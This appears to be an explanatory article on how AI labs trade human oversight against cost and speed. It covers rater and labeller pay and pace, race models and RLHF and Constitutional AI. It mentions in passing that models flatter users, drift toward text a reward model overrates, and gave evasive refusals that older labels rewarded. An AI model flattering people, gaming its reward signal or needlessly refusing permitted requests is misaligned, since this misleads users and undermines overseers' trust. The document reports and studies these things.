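# Human oversight at AI labs: how safeguards are weighed against cost, speed and revenue

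## The choice between human checks and cheaper ones

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking, correcting or vetoing what a model learns, says or does, or whether its developer releases it. Companies that build large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay contract workers to compare answers and specialists to write them. They ask their own staff to try to break a product before launch, and some have committees that can advise against launching. All of this costs money, and most of it takes time. The companies can usually save money by using a less qualified person or another model instead, or by skipping the check.

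Replacing a human check with a cheaper one is often sensible. Marking school arithmetic, for example, doesn't require a physicist. But companies competing for customers and revenue may choose the cheaper check too often, including when the more expensive one would have been worth its price to everyone affected. Whether they do is an empirical question, as is whether boards, trusts, outside evaluators or whistleblower protection have ever changed a decision. Economic theory gives reasons to expect a bias towards cheaper checks and some reasons to doubt it, and both are easier to judge alongside the choices companies actually make.

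### From labelling to release

A chat model begins as a base model, a program that has learnt from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Even at this stage people are optional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.)

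To turn the base model into an assistant, developers need labelled data, which people produce by judging examples (harmful or not, better or worse) so that a model can learn from them. They also need ideal answers for the model to imitate. Either humans or existing models write these, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT. Pay for human writers varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4m a day, or roughly $130 each. Simple labels cost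 far less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about eight cents and a model's label a tenth of a cent.

Next, the model writes answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the records of which answer a judge preferred are called preference data. A developer can instead use a model as the judge, which is called AI feedback, or have a model grader score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It can also use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which cost almost nothing. OpenAI combines several such signals and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A company can therefore pay for excellent human judgement and still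 give more weight to a cheaper signal.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement for labelling, in which models do most of the work and experts spend their limited time on the difficult cases. The experts' comments help the models revise the labelling instructions, and the revised instructions outperformed a set that experts had written by hand. Using fewer expert hours therefore does not necessarily make oversight worse.

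OpenAI says a ChatGPT update in 2025 went through automated tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and finally an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. The company reserved red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm before release, for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so smaller updates could skip it. It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

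Expert testing is slow as well as expensive. An oncologist may charge up to $500 an hour to label model outputs, and *Metric Match* (2026) notes that some tasks take several hours and that the experts may then disagree. According to its system card, Anthropic uses both human-run and automated evaluations of biological risk, and crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for some.

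The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Large developers do this under a safety framework, a set of written rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to the same document, OpenAI increasingly uses automated tests because models now improve too often for slower methods to keep up, and experts do occasional "deep dives" to check that these tests measure the right things.

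| Stage | Expert people | Cheaper people | A model | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing example answers | Lawyers, doctors, engineers | Crowd workers | An existing model writes them | Raw text goes in unread |
| Scoring answers in training | Specialists compare them | Crowd workers; users' clicks | AI feedback; a model grader with a rubric | The developer leaves a quality unscored |
| Testing | Staff experts, specialist red teams | Crowd workers; users in an A/B test | Automated test suites | A minor update skips the test |
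| Release | A committee studies the evidence | One product manager signs off | Software applies a pass mark | The update ships by default |

### Who bears the harm

In an example with invented numbers, a developer could run one more round of expert testing before a launch. The round would cost $3m, including the testers' pay and the revenue lost to delay, and would remove a 2% chance of an accident that would do $500m of harm. The expected saving is 0.02 × $500m = $10m, so the expected net benefit to society as a whole is $7m.

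Now suppose that the company itself would bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, while users and strangers bear the rest. Its own expected saving is $1m. It would be spending $3m to save $1m, so it skips the check. In general a company that looks only at its own accounts buys a check when

*share of harm borne × probability removed × size of harm > cost of the check*

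and here the two sides meet at a share of 30%.

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, illustrates this with a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes. The buyer has a reason to care about the brakes, which gives the manufacturer one too, but a pedestrian the car might hit has no contract with either of them.

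Poor information makes the problem worse, and can lead a company to skip worthwhile testing even if it would bear all the harm from an accident. If the managers in the example believed that the testing would remove a 0.5% chance of an accident instead of 2%, they would expect it to save $2.5m, less than its $3m cost, and would decline it. The cost appears in a budget, while the reduction in risk has to be estimated. An honest manager could err in either direction, but commercial pressure gives managers a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

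### Measured work crowds out unmeasured work

A company may sincerely want good oversight and still get poor work from the people it pays. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this can happen. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill what is on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

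The formal argument is clearest in their model of a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder can give attention *t*₁ to things nobody can measure, such as care over details, and attention *t*₂ to something measurable, such as finishing on time. Four assumptions do the work:

1. The builder's effort costs *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Only the total matters, so moving an hour from care to punctuality costs the builder nothing.
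2. The wage is *αx* + *β*, where *x* is the measure of punctuality, *α* the bonus rate and *β* a fixed sum.
3. People do not dislike all work. Up to some number of hours the builder will work without a bonus, and will divide the time as the homeowner asks.
4. Care is essential. With *t*₁ = 0 the job is worthless to the homeowner, however punctual it is.

If the contract pays any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns the builder money and an hour spent on care earns none, so the builder spends every hour on punctuality and the value of the job falls to zero. With no bonus, the builder has no reason to favour either, so he follows instructions and does both. The best contract of this form is therefore a flat wage, even if the builder has no aversion to risk, whereas earlier theory had explained weak bonuses mainly by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

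The same reasoning applies to an AI company. When labellers are paid per label, the company can easily count the labels but not measure how much thought went into them. A product team has a launch date and benchmark scores to meet, while a tester's sense that something is off with the model isn't captured by any metric. If promotions depend on what is measured, employees will focus on that.

But the result depends on the first assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when one kind of work makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task becomes more desirable, because it also encourages more of the unmeasured one. An automated test suite that shows an expert where to look might have this effect. As an alternative to flat pay, they find that the employer does best to split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure tasks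 to another with weak ones. At an AI company, this would mean having reviewers whose pay and prospects do not depend on the launch. The model does not address whether the people who do have a launch date would take the reviewers' findings into account.

### Rivals who fear losing

In the worked example, competition can raise the cost of delay. If a rival is about to launch, three weeks of testing may lose the company more customers than it would have a year earlier. If that raises the cost of the hypothetical check from $3m to $6m, the company will pay for it only if it would bear at least 60% of the harm.

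*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, so a rival's success is as good as the team's own when *e* = 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

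Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Let one team shave a sliver *ε* off its safety:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

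The teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle on *s* = ½ and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. Surprisingly, knowledge increases it. If two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster.

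These are strong assumptions for a company deciding whether to hire more testers. Under them, there is one prize and one decision, and precautions only slow a team down. Real developers release several models a year and serve customers at the same time as their competitors. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always worth much, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They treat their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

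*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can observe each other and adjust their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels the firms may race or hold back, and when the risk is high enough, holding back is the only equilibrium. Visibility helps in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. The effect of information in the older model therefore seems to depend on that model having a single round.

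Self-interest, then, restrains these firms through fear of their own ruin. The ordinary risks of a release, such as bad medical advice or a leak of private data, seldom threaten a large developer's existence, so they fall at the low-risk end, where the model predicts that firms will race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race and the externality together. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to spend on becoming more capable, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. The externality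 accounts for the rest. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of any actual lab. They also leave out losses to everyone other than the labs, which are the larger part of the externality in the $500m example.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a better immediate payoff but carried a growing risk of a setback. They had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal taste for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. Participants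 did play unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. This pattern is plausible, but the researchers found it by searching the data after the planned tests had failed, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

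### Why the dearer check can pay

Companies also have incentives not to skimp on safety. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, and an accident damages the seller's reputation. Courts can award damages, and legislators can impose rules that the whole industry would rather have avoided. Askell and colleagues describe these incentives in detail, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also grants that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of competition. In the worked example, the company that bears 10% of the harm would break even if a better tested model brought in only $2m of extra revenue.

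Competition can raise spending on people, as the market for expert labour shows. AI companies choose to pay for human judgement, including from lawyers at $400 an hour, because it makes models better at work that customers pay for. When a rival makes progress, they have a reason to buy more of it.

A company that cared only about profit would pay for human checks only where the company itself benefited. A lawyer who improves the contracts its model writes earns it money, but a tester who discovers that the model flatters lonely users into bad decisions may cost it some. Askell and colleagues think the ordinary incentives to make products safe are probably weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because customers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model for themselves. They also warn against assuming that real AI companies care only about profit. The people who run and work at these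 companies care what their products do, and treating them as if they don't may help make that true.

### What would show a systematic bias

Theory, then, points towards too little oversight where harm falls on outsiders, where quality is hard to measure and where rivals are close, and it predicts no particular bias elsewhere. Evidence of a systematic bias would have to show that, among decisions of similar risk, companies choose weaker checks more often when commercial pressure is greater. A weaker check is one that catches less, so replacing people with a model that finds the same faults at a hundredth of the price saves money without weakening oversight.

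A collection of scandals cannot establish whether haste makes releases more likely to fail. In an invented example, a company makes 100 releases and hurries 60 of them. Ten go badly wrong, and newspapers blame haste for six. Six failures in 60 hurried releases and four in 40 unhurried ones are both 10%, so haste made no difference. Only someone who knew about the 90 uneventful releases could tell. Launches that a cautious reviewer stopped may also be missing from the public record.

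Better evidence would start from a full list of decisions, including those that were delayed or cancelled. It would include comparisons of the same company before and after a rival's launch, or of companies under more and less financial strain, as well as what the stronger check found when someone ran it. If the errors were innocent, companies would also sometimes pay for testing that was not worth the money. AI developers publish little of this evidence, and researchers are more likely to find it in older industries with long records of inspections and accidents.

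Single cases are still useful because they can show the mechanism working or failing to work, provided the same four things are known about each. The first is what the more expensive and cheaper options were, and what each would have cost. The second is who decided, and whether anyone else could have stopped the decision. The third is what pressure there was at the time from a rival, a deadline or a revenue target, and whether a document or witness supports this or the only evidence is that the dates coincide. The fourth is the result, which is the hardest to establish when the company took the cheaper option, because nobody knows what a check would have found until someone runs it.

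## Contract workers who label data and rate answers

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text about sexual abuse, murder and self-harm to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. OpenAI needed examples labelled by people to build a program that could recognise such text. The program later became part of ChatGPT, where it screens out toxic answers before users see them. Perrigo (2023) described the arrangement in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME magazine article based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the labellers.

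OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. The workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Most were junior labellers with a basic salary of about $170 a month, a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the analysts who checked the labels.

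The workers and Sama also disagree about pace, which probably matters more than pay for the quality of the labels. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Without breaks, a labeller has about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Reading 1,000 words at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes over four minutes. Labellers therefore had time to read almost everything at Sama's figure, but at the workers' figures they could read a long passage properly only when short ones had left them time to spare.

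All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally. They could see "wellness" counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted them labelling. One said Sama had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. It also said it had set no productivity targets, and that pay and mental health were Sama's responsibility.

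OpenAI agreed to the price and Sama set the wages, but it is unclear why the labellers worked at the pace they did. An hourly fee gives a contractor no direct reason to hurry, although a fixed total or the hope of further work might. Cost is unlikely to have prevented slower work. Spending twice as long on every passage would have added about $200,000 to the bill, and by January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Perrigo does not report that anyone at either company considered this option, or that a rival or a launch date explains the pace. He also gives no error rate for the labels. The one hard case he describes involves a labeller who could not tell whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document that records her question contains no reply.

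Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began collecting images for a separate OpenAI project and delivered 1,400 of them, some filed under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, so it stopped the project and cancelled the rest of its OpenAI work. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it never wanted such images and did not open them. Four workers said their managers instead cited TIME's exposé that month of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the exposé appeared, Sama's chief executive told colleagues they would be winding down the OpenAI work. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs.

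The Facebook exposé led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful union vote, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. The lawsuit concerns Facebook's moderators, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. In April 2025, content moderators in nine countries formed a global union alliance.

### Google's raters

Commercial pressure is easier to see at Google. For *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed people who rated answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. They worked for suppliers such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Six of them said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had increased as Google competed with OpenAI. Documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and Search Engine Land's *Google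 search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, citing Insider, reports that the shortest was 60 seconds.

In its guidelines, Google asked raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One sample answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, which Google treated as a minor error. That seems reasonable for a film, but raters without medical training were also assessing answers about medication. Another example concerned evidence about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

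In May 2023 an Appen rater, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The following month, shortly after offering six raters bonuses to work longer hours, Appen dismissed them, citing business conditions. They accused Appen of punishing them for organising in a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American workers' right to organise. Appen reinstated them within weeks. Google told Alba that ratings do not directly affect its models' output, that it has many other ways of improving accuracy, and that some of the worried raters may have been working on tone or presentation rather than accuracy.

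From 2023, GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplied many of Gemini's raters. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports starting pay of $16 an hour for generalists and $20 for "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. In *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, an anthropologist told The Christian Science Monitor that her team of four had got through 12,000 queries in four days. If they shared the queries equally and worked eight-hour days, each query took an average of 38 seconds. Other workers' written testimony describes nearly a thousand tasks a day, or about one every 29 seconds. Some of these tasks may have needed only a click, so the averages don't show that any particular rating was careless.

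A rule change in December 2024 is more revealing, because the more expensive practice was already in place. Raters had been able to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics, so that someone better qualified could take it. Google then reportedly told GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip such prompts, but should rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays TechCrunch's reporting on the internal guidance. It also includes Google's reply that raters judge style and format too, and that their ratings are a helpful measure "when taken in aggregate".

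This defence works for some errors. Suppose that 101 raters compare the same two answers and that each, independently, has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if the worse answer contains a wrong dose and sounds more confident, each rater might have only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, and the majority would then be right about 2% of the time. Adding more raters of the same kind would lower that figure further, and one pharmacist would be more useful than all of them. The notes about missing knowledge could solve the problem if Google discards or discounts the ratings that carry them, but Google does not say in its reply that it does so.

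Raters who tried to change their conditions met resistance. On 21 January 2025 Ricardo Levario, a team leader among the super raters, and other union members sent about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic restricted the use of its internal social channels. Levario complained to Hitachi and lost his job the same month. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes the union's case at the NLRB and a recording in which a manager encourages staff to share memes but not to talk about money or days off. Fraizer reports two more dismissals connected with organising, and hundreds of layoffs in early 2025. Google responded that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions.

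Google also says that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. But if the reports about the skipping rule are right, Google decides how its suppliers' raters must judge an answer while denying responsibility for their hours and pay. The NLRB rejected a similar denial in April 2026, when it ruled that Google and Accenture were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts and had to bargain with their union (Bloomberg Government, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google maintains that it is not their employer and plans to appeal (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters.

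### OpenAI's reviewers in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was paying people to make much more demanding judgements. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation, and summarise what the user seems to want. They then score and criticise several possible answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Reviewers also mark down answers that flatter the user or present ChatGPT as a person.

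Such faults are hard to judge with automated tests, because the right amount of warmth depends on who is asking and why. The reviewers therefore see a lot of context, sometimes including a summary of the user's earlier questions and where the user may live. This reduces users' privacy. OpenAI removes usernames and uses a model to delete personal details from conversations, but admits that the model misses some. A person who works with the prompts doubted that users know anyone reads them, and some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they write private. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

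Some of OpenAI's contractors have used AI to do their judging for them. A second article by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, draws on three contractors and on internal documents, one of which refers to projects with more than ten thousand workers. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, and other contractors check that they comply. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule, and one of them said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter over doubts about the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for the work.

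Reviewers have to spot AI use by eye. They are not allowed to use grammar checkers or AI detectors, which they are told are unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they are not allowed to tell a colleague why they suspect AI, since that would help others hide it. This method can work on written criticism, but it is much less likely to catch someone who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that one. The secrecy also makes it hard for an honest worker who often uses dashes to answer an accusation.

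The dismissals do not show how common the practice is, but Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tried to measure it among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from keystrokes and the text itself that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI use. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to paste text cut that share by about half. But asking also seems to have made the work worse in at least one respect, because those workers' summaries included fewer of the essential keywords.

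These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for OpenAI's contractors, who risk dismissal. Rating also differs from summarising, because a good summary is useful whoever wrote it, but OpenAI pays Lily's reviewers for a human reaction. If a reviewer asks a chatbot whether an answer is too flattering, OpenAI unknowingly pays a person's wage for AI feedback that it could have bought directly for a fraction of the price. OpenAI also has no say in which chatbot the reviewer uses, and that chatbot may share the fault OpenAI is trying to remove.

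Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answers, or chose at random, to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. One saboteur would matter little if many people judge each answer, but if only one person does, every bad choice goes into the data unless someone checks it.

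### How a check can become a formality

Sabotage is probably rare, but an ordinary worker may have good reasons to rush. In an example with invented numbers, a platform pays $1 for each rating it accepts. A careful rating takes six minutes and is always right, so the worker earns $10 an hour. A rushed one takes two minutes and is wrong 30% of the time. If the platform never checks, rushing earns $30 an hour. If it checks every rating and refuses to pay for the wrong ones, rushing still earns $21. Careful work pays better only if rushed ratings are wrong more than two-thirds of the time, or if the platform removes people who make mistakes. A platform that could check every rating would also not need the worker, because it would already know the right answers.

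Some companies pay by the task. The Pulitzer Center reports that Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, pays for each accurately completed task and nothing for the weeks some workers spend waiting for one. Google's raters and Sama's labellers earned hourly wages or salaries, so piece rates cannot explain how they worked. But a time limit can have a similar effect on a worker who wants to be careful. Suppose an answer makes six factual claims, one of which is false, and each takes a minute to look up. A rater with three minutes can check only three of them, and will miss the false one half the time. The recorded rating doesn't show how many claims the rater checked.

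Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. Bard's raters told Alba that they did not know where the answers came from or where their ratings went, and that they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators may no longer ask each other too many questions, although they must be 97% accurate. How GlobalLogic measures accuracy is unclear. If it counts agreement with other moderators, someone who notices an unusual problem is safest giving the answer they expect everyone else to give.

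Promoting workers without raising their pay can also weaken second checks. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* includes a survey of staff in which 70% of those promoted had received no raise. According to the letter, people were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers as a result, which would leave fewer people to catch a hurried colleague's mistakes. The union was arguing for higher pay, so it had reason to stress the damage.

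### The union's survey

The same union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), has the broadest evidence on whether American raters feel able to do the job properly. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers and earned a median of $15 an hour. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training.

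It is uncertain how far these figures apply to other raters. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to see it and respond. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed supporting organisations that "build worker power" among its aims. Only people living and working in the United States could take part. The report also contains small errors. For example, it says 86% of workers worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but its figures for those who worry often and those who worry sometimes add up to 89%.

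A union has an interest in linking bad working conditions to bad AI, since customers who don't care about raters' wages may care about wrong answers. Google has an interest in playing down the influence of ratings. But raters are well placed to know whether they had time to finish a task, and their complaints about time and expertise match the guidelines that journalists obtained. The survey is good evidence that many raters have these problems, but a less reliable guide to the exact share.

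### Worse conditions or worse labels?

Researchers have measured the workers' conditions far more thoroughly than the quality of their labels. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers through 40,903 tasks and found a median wage of $3.76 an hour, not counting the unpaid time they spent finding tasks and dealing with clients. Fairwork, a research project that scores online work platforms, studied 250 workers on the five platforms that AI companies use most for gig work. TIME reported that these workers spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks and earned an average of $2.15 an hour counting that time. A 2022 study found that workers in the Global South spent about 34% of their time on unpaid tasks, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

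These findings matter for the workers' sake, but they do not show that the labels were wrong. Badly paid people can work very accurately, and Perrigo's article does not rule out that Sama's labels were excellent. High pay does not guarantee care either, though it can buy expertise. For example, OpenAI paid a Stanford doctoral student $100 an hour to write hard reasoning questions, as he recounts in Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024).

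A few of the sources give evidence about the labels themselves. Allison Harbin, who holds a doctorate in English and worked on Gemini, told the Monitor that she and her colleagues were giving "the rubber stamp" to plagiarism and inaccurate responses because they needed the money. Cox's contractor admitted choosing bad answers. Both accounts are first-hand, but neither worker could say how many ratings were affected or whether the models became worse. The dismissals for using AI show that some ratings were not the human judgements OpenAI had paid for, which is a failure of oversight even if the ratings were right. Google's change to its skipping rule is the strongest of these cases because it shows the company deliberately accepting less qualified judgement, whether or not any worker was careless. However, nobody has published a comparison of ratings before and after that change.

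A company could cheaply test whether time limits make ratings worse. It could have raters judge 1,000 answers under the usual limit, then have equally skilled raters spend 15 minutes on each. At $20 an hour, the slower ratings would cost $5,000. Specialists could then settle the disagreements, at a higher cost. Google and OpenAI may well have run tests like this, since they have good reason to find out which ratings they can trust. If the slower ratings were no better, the time limits would be a sensible way to save money.

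The standards others have proposed for data work would not fill this gap. Fairwork's researchers say that a platform with a perfect score of ten meets only a bare minimum. The Stanford student's group recommended telling workers in advance what an assignment contains, letting them move to less disturbing projects and blurring graphic images. These measures would have helped Sama's labellers, but a platform could adopt all of them and still assign a question about drug doses to a worker who has no medical training and only three minutes to spend on it.

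## Replacing human feedback with model feedback in training

A rater's verdict seldom reaches a chat model directly. Developers use the verdicts to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores then train the first. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method OpenAI used. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*. The gap between two numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

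*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The reward model then scores the chat model's answers during its training, and nobody reads them at this stage. The chat model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting point.

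Labellers preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The human judgements were therefore very valuable to OpenAI. But Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the model had learnt the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

The reward model already does the scoring, so a developer can also remove people from the previous step by having another model choose between the answers used to train it.

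### Anthropic's written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic used a model instead of people to judge which answer was less harmful, but kept human preferences about which was more helpful. The main human contribution to the harm judgements was a list of 16 principles, one of which told the model to prefer whichever answer sounded more like a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

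In the first of two training stages, Anthropic took a model that people had trained to be helpful and gave it requests such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. It did this four times for each request, and Anthropic trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model chose between them based on one of the principles. Anthropic usually recorded the probability the feedback model gave each answer, so the training data reflected how close each choice was. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which Anthropic combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

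Crowd workers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues report the results as Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels. The paper does not give a price for either AI or human labels.

The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected them under older instructions that tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", but it told the workers in the new test to prefer answers that explained an objection. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap. That would have required another round of paid work, whereas a developer using AI feedback can rewrite a principle and rerun the labelling. Bai and colleagues list saving time in this way among their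 motives.

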